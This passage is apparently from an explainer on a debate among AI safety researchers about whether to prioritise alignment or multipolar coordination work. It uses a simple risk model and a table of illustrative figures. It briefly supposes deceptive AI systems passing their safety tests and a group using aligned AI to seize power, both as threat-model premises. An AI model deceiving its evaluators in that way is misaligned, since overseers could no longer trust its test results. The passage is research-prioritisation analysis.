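Pass-through and neglect don't settle the choice if one field addresses a much larger risk. A simple model, which doesn't come from any of the people in the dispute, can show how their premises affect the answer. Let *a* be the chance that deployed systems are poorly aligned. If they are, *c* is the chance that coordination fails to prevent a catastrophe. If they are well aligned, *k* is the chance of a multipolar catastrophe anyway. Then

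risk = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*k*.

The table shows this calculation for two illustrative sets of numbers. The last three rows show how many percentage points the risk falls if researchers reduce one of the three numbers by a tenth of its value.

| | Misalignment is the main danger | Multipolar failure is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, poor alignment | 30% | 5% |
| *c*, failed coordination | 60% | 60% |
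| *k*, catastrophe despite alignment | 2% | 15% |
| Total risk | 19.4% | 17.3% |
| Share of the risk that solving alignment removes | 90% | 13% |
| Fall in risk if *a* is a tenth lower | 1.74 points | 0.23 points |
| Fall in risk if *c* is a tenth lower | 1.80 points | 0.30 points |
| Fall in risk if *k* is a tenth lower | 0.14 points | 1.43 points |

The total risk is nearly the same in both columns, but solving alignment removes most of it in one column and little of it in the other. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore give a newcomer opposite advice about which field to join.

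Each number depends on premises that the participants dispute. *a* is high if companies stop at alignment that is good enough to sell, if competition leads them to remove checks, or if deceptive systems pass their tests, and low if alignment comes by default. *c* depends on whether anyone gives a timely warning, whether leaders believe it, and whether they can make an agreement that holds. *k* depends on whether people can keep control while well-aligned systems compete, and whether those systems can bargain without disaster.

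Reducing *c* helps slightly more than reducing *a* in both columns. The effects are close because misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in the model only if coordination also fails, so preventing either failure is enough, as Shah said of the two stories from 2021. Reducing *a* helps slightly less because a world without misalignment still faces the risk *k*. If *k* were larger than *c*, better alignment would increase the total risk. That could happen if misaligned systems frightened governments into acting while aligned ones made them complacent.

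The model also shows where Shulman and Critch may differ. Shulman thought alignment would remove a supermajority of the risk. If a supermajority is two thirds, *a* is 30% and *c* is 60%, then *k* must be below about 8%. Critch attributed more of the risk to other problems than to misalignment. With the same *a* and *c*, *k* would have to be above 26%, but if *a* is only 5%, *k* has to be just above 3%. Both men could believe that *k* is 5% and disagree only about how likely companies are to solve alignment. In that case, better evidence about hidden misalignment might settle their argument, but more stories about aligned systems causing disasters wouldn't.

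The order can reverse when one field is much smaller than the other. Suppose 600 people work on reducing *a* and 50 on reducing *k*, and each field's progress depends on its proportional growth. One more person then adds 12 times as much, proportionally, to the smaller field. In the first column, cutting *a* by a tenth is worth about 12 times as much as cutting *k* by a tenth, so a recruit would do about as much good in either field. If only half of the progress on alignment reaches deployed systems, the recruit to the smaller field would do about twice as much good, even though misalignment is by far the larger danger. In the second column, reducing *k* is clearly better with or without this adjustment.

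The model simplifies a great deal. It treats alignment as a yes-or-no property, which Critch objected to, and it leaves out a small group using aligned AI to seize power, unless you count that under *k*. It also assumes each project affects only one number, but interpretability research can help a company find a hidden fault, an inspector enforce a treaty and two aligned systems trust each other. If a project reduced all three numbers by only 3%, it would lower the risk by 1.1 points in the first column and 0.6 in the second. In each column, that is less than the drop in risk from reducing the best number by 10%, but much more than the drop from reducing the worst by 10%. Someone who can't decide which column is closer to the truth has a good reason to prefer such a project.

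### Choosing for one person

Uncertainty also brings the estimated values of the specialised fields closer together. Somebody who thought the two columns equally likely would expect a one-tenth cut to be worth about 1.0 point for *a*, 1.1 for *c* and 0.8 for *k*. Before adjusting for neglect, these gaps are small enough that a person who would be twice as productive in one field as in another should choose the field that suits them. Productivity differences of that size are common, since people who find a subject dull tend to do it badly or leave.

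Shah reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thought that for any given person, the choice between alignment and coordination mattered little compared with which of the two interested them more, and Critch agreed emphatically. Their advice is weaker for someone who is equally suited to several fields or confident that one column is right, because the choice of field can then change how much they add by a factor of six or more.

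Critch's scores suggest that a student might learn more by starting in one field and contribute more by moving to another. He rated agent foundations highest for educational value, at 8, because he thought it did most to question faulty assumptions about existential safety. He gave accountability the top score for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value, because there was still so little technical work to learn from.

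Christiano supported many ways of helping society cope with future problems, and he didn't claim that alignment was the most important thing to work on. He thought that research to make AI better at tasks useful for guiding society was among the most important besides alignment. But multi-agent learning and computational social choice were not near the top of his list.

Critch said alignment researchers kept thinking he was telling them to stop, when he meant that alignment "isn't the only game in town". He wanted newcomers who care about extinction to have more ways to contribute, and he wondered whether he should simply encourage people to work on both problems. Christiano replied that Critch had written that the next deep-thinking researcher should not go into making alignment cheaper or better, and that this sounded a lot like advice against working on it. Christiano hadn't taken it as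 a request that he or Shah change fields. He was more concerned about its effect on students at Critch's research centre, who had not yet chosen a field.
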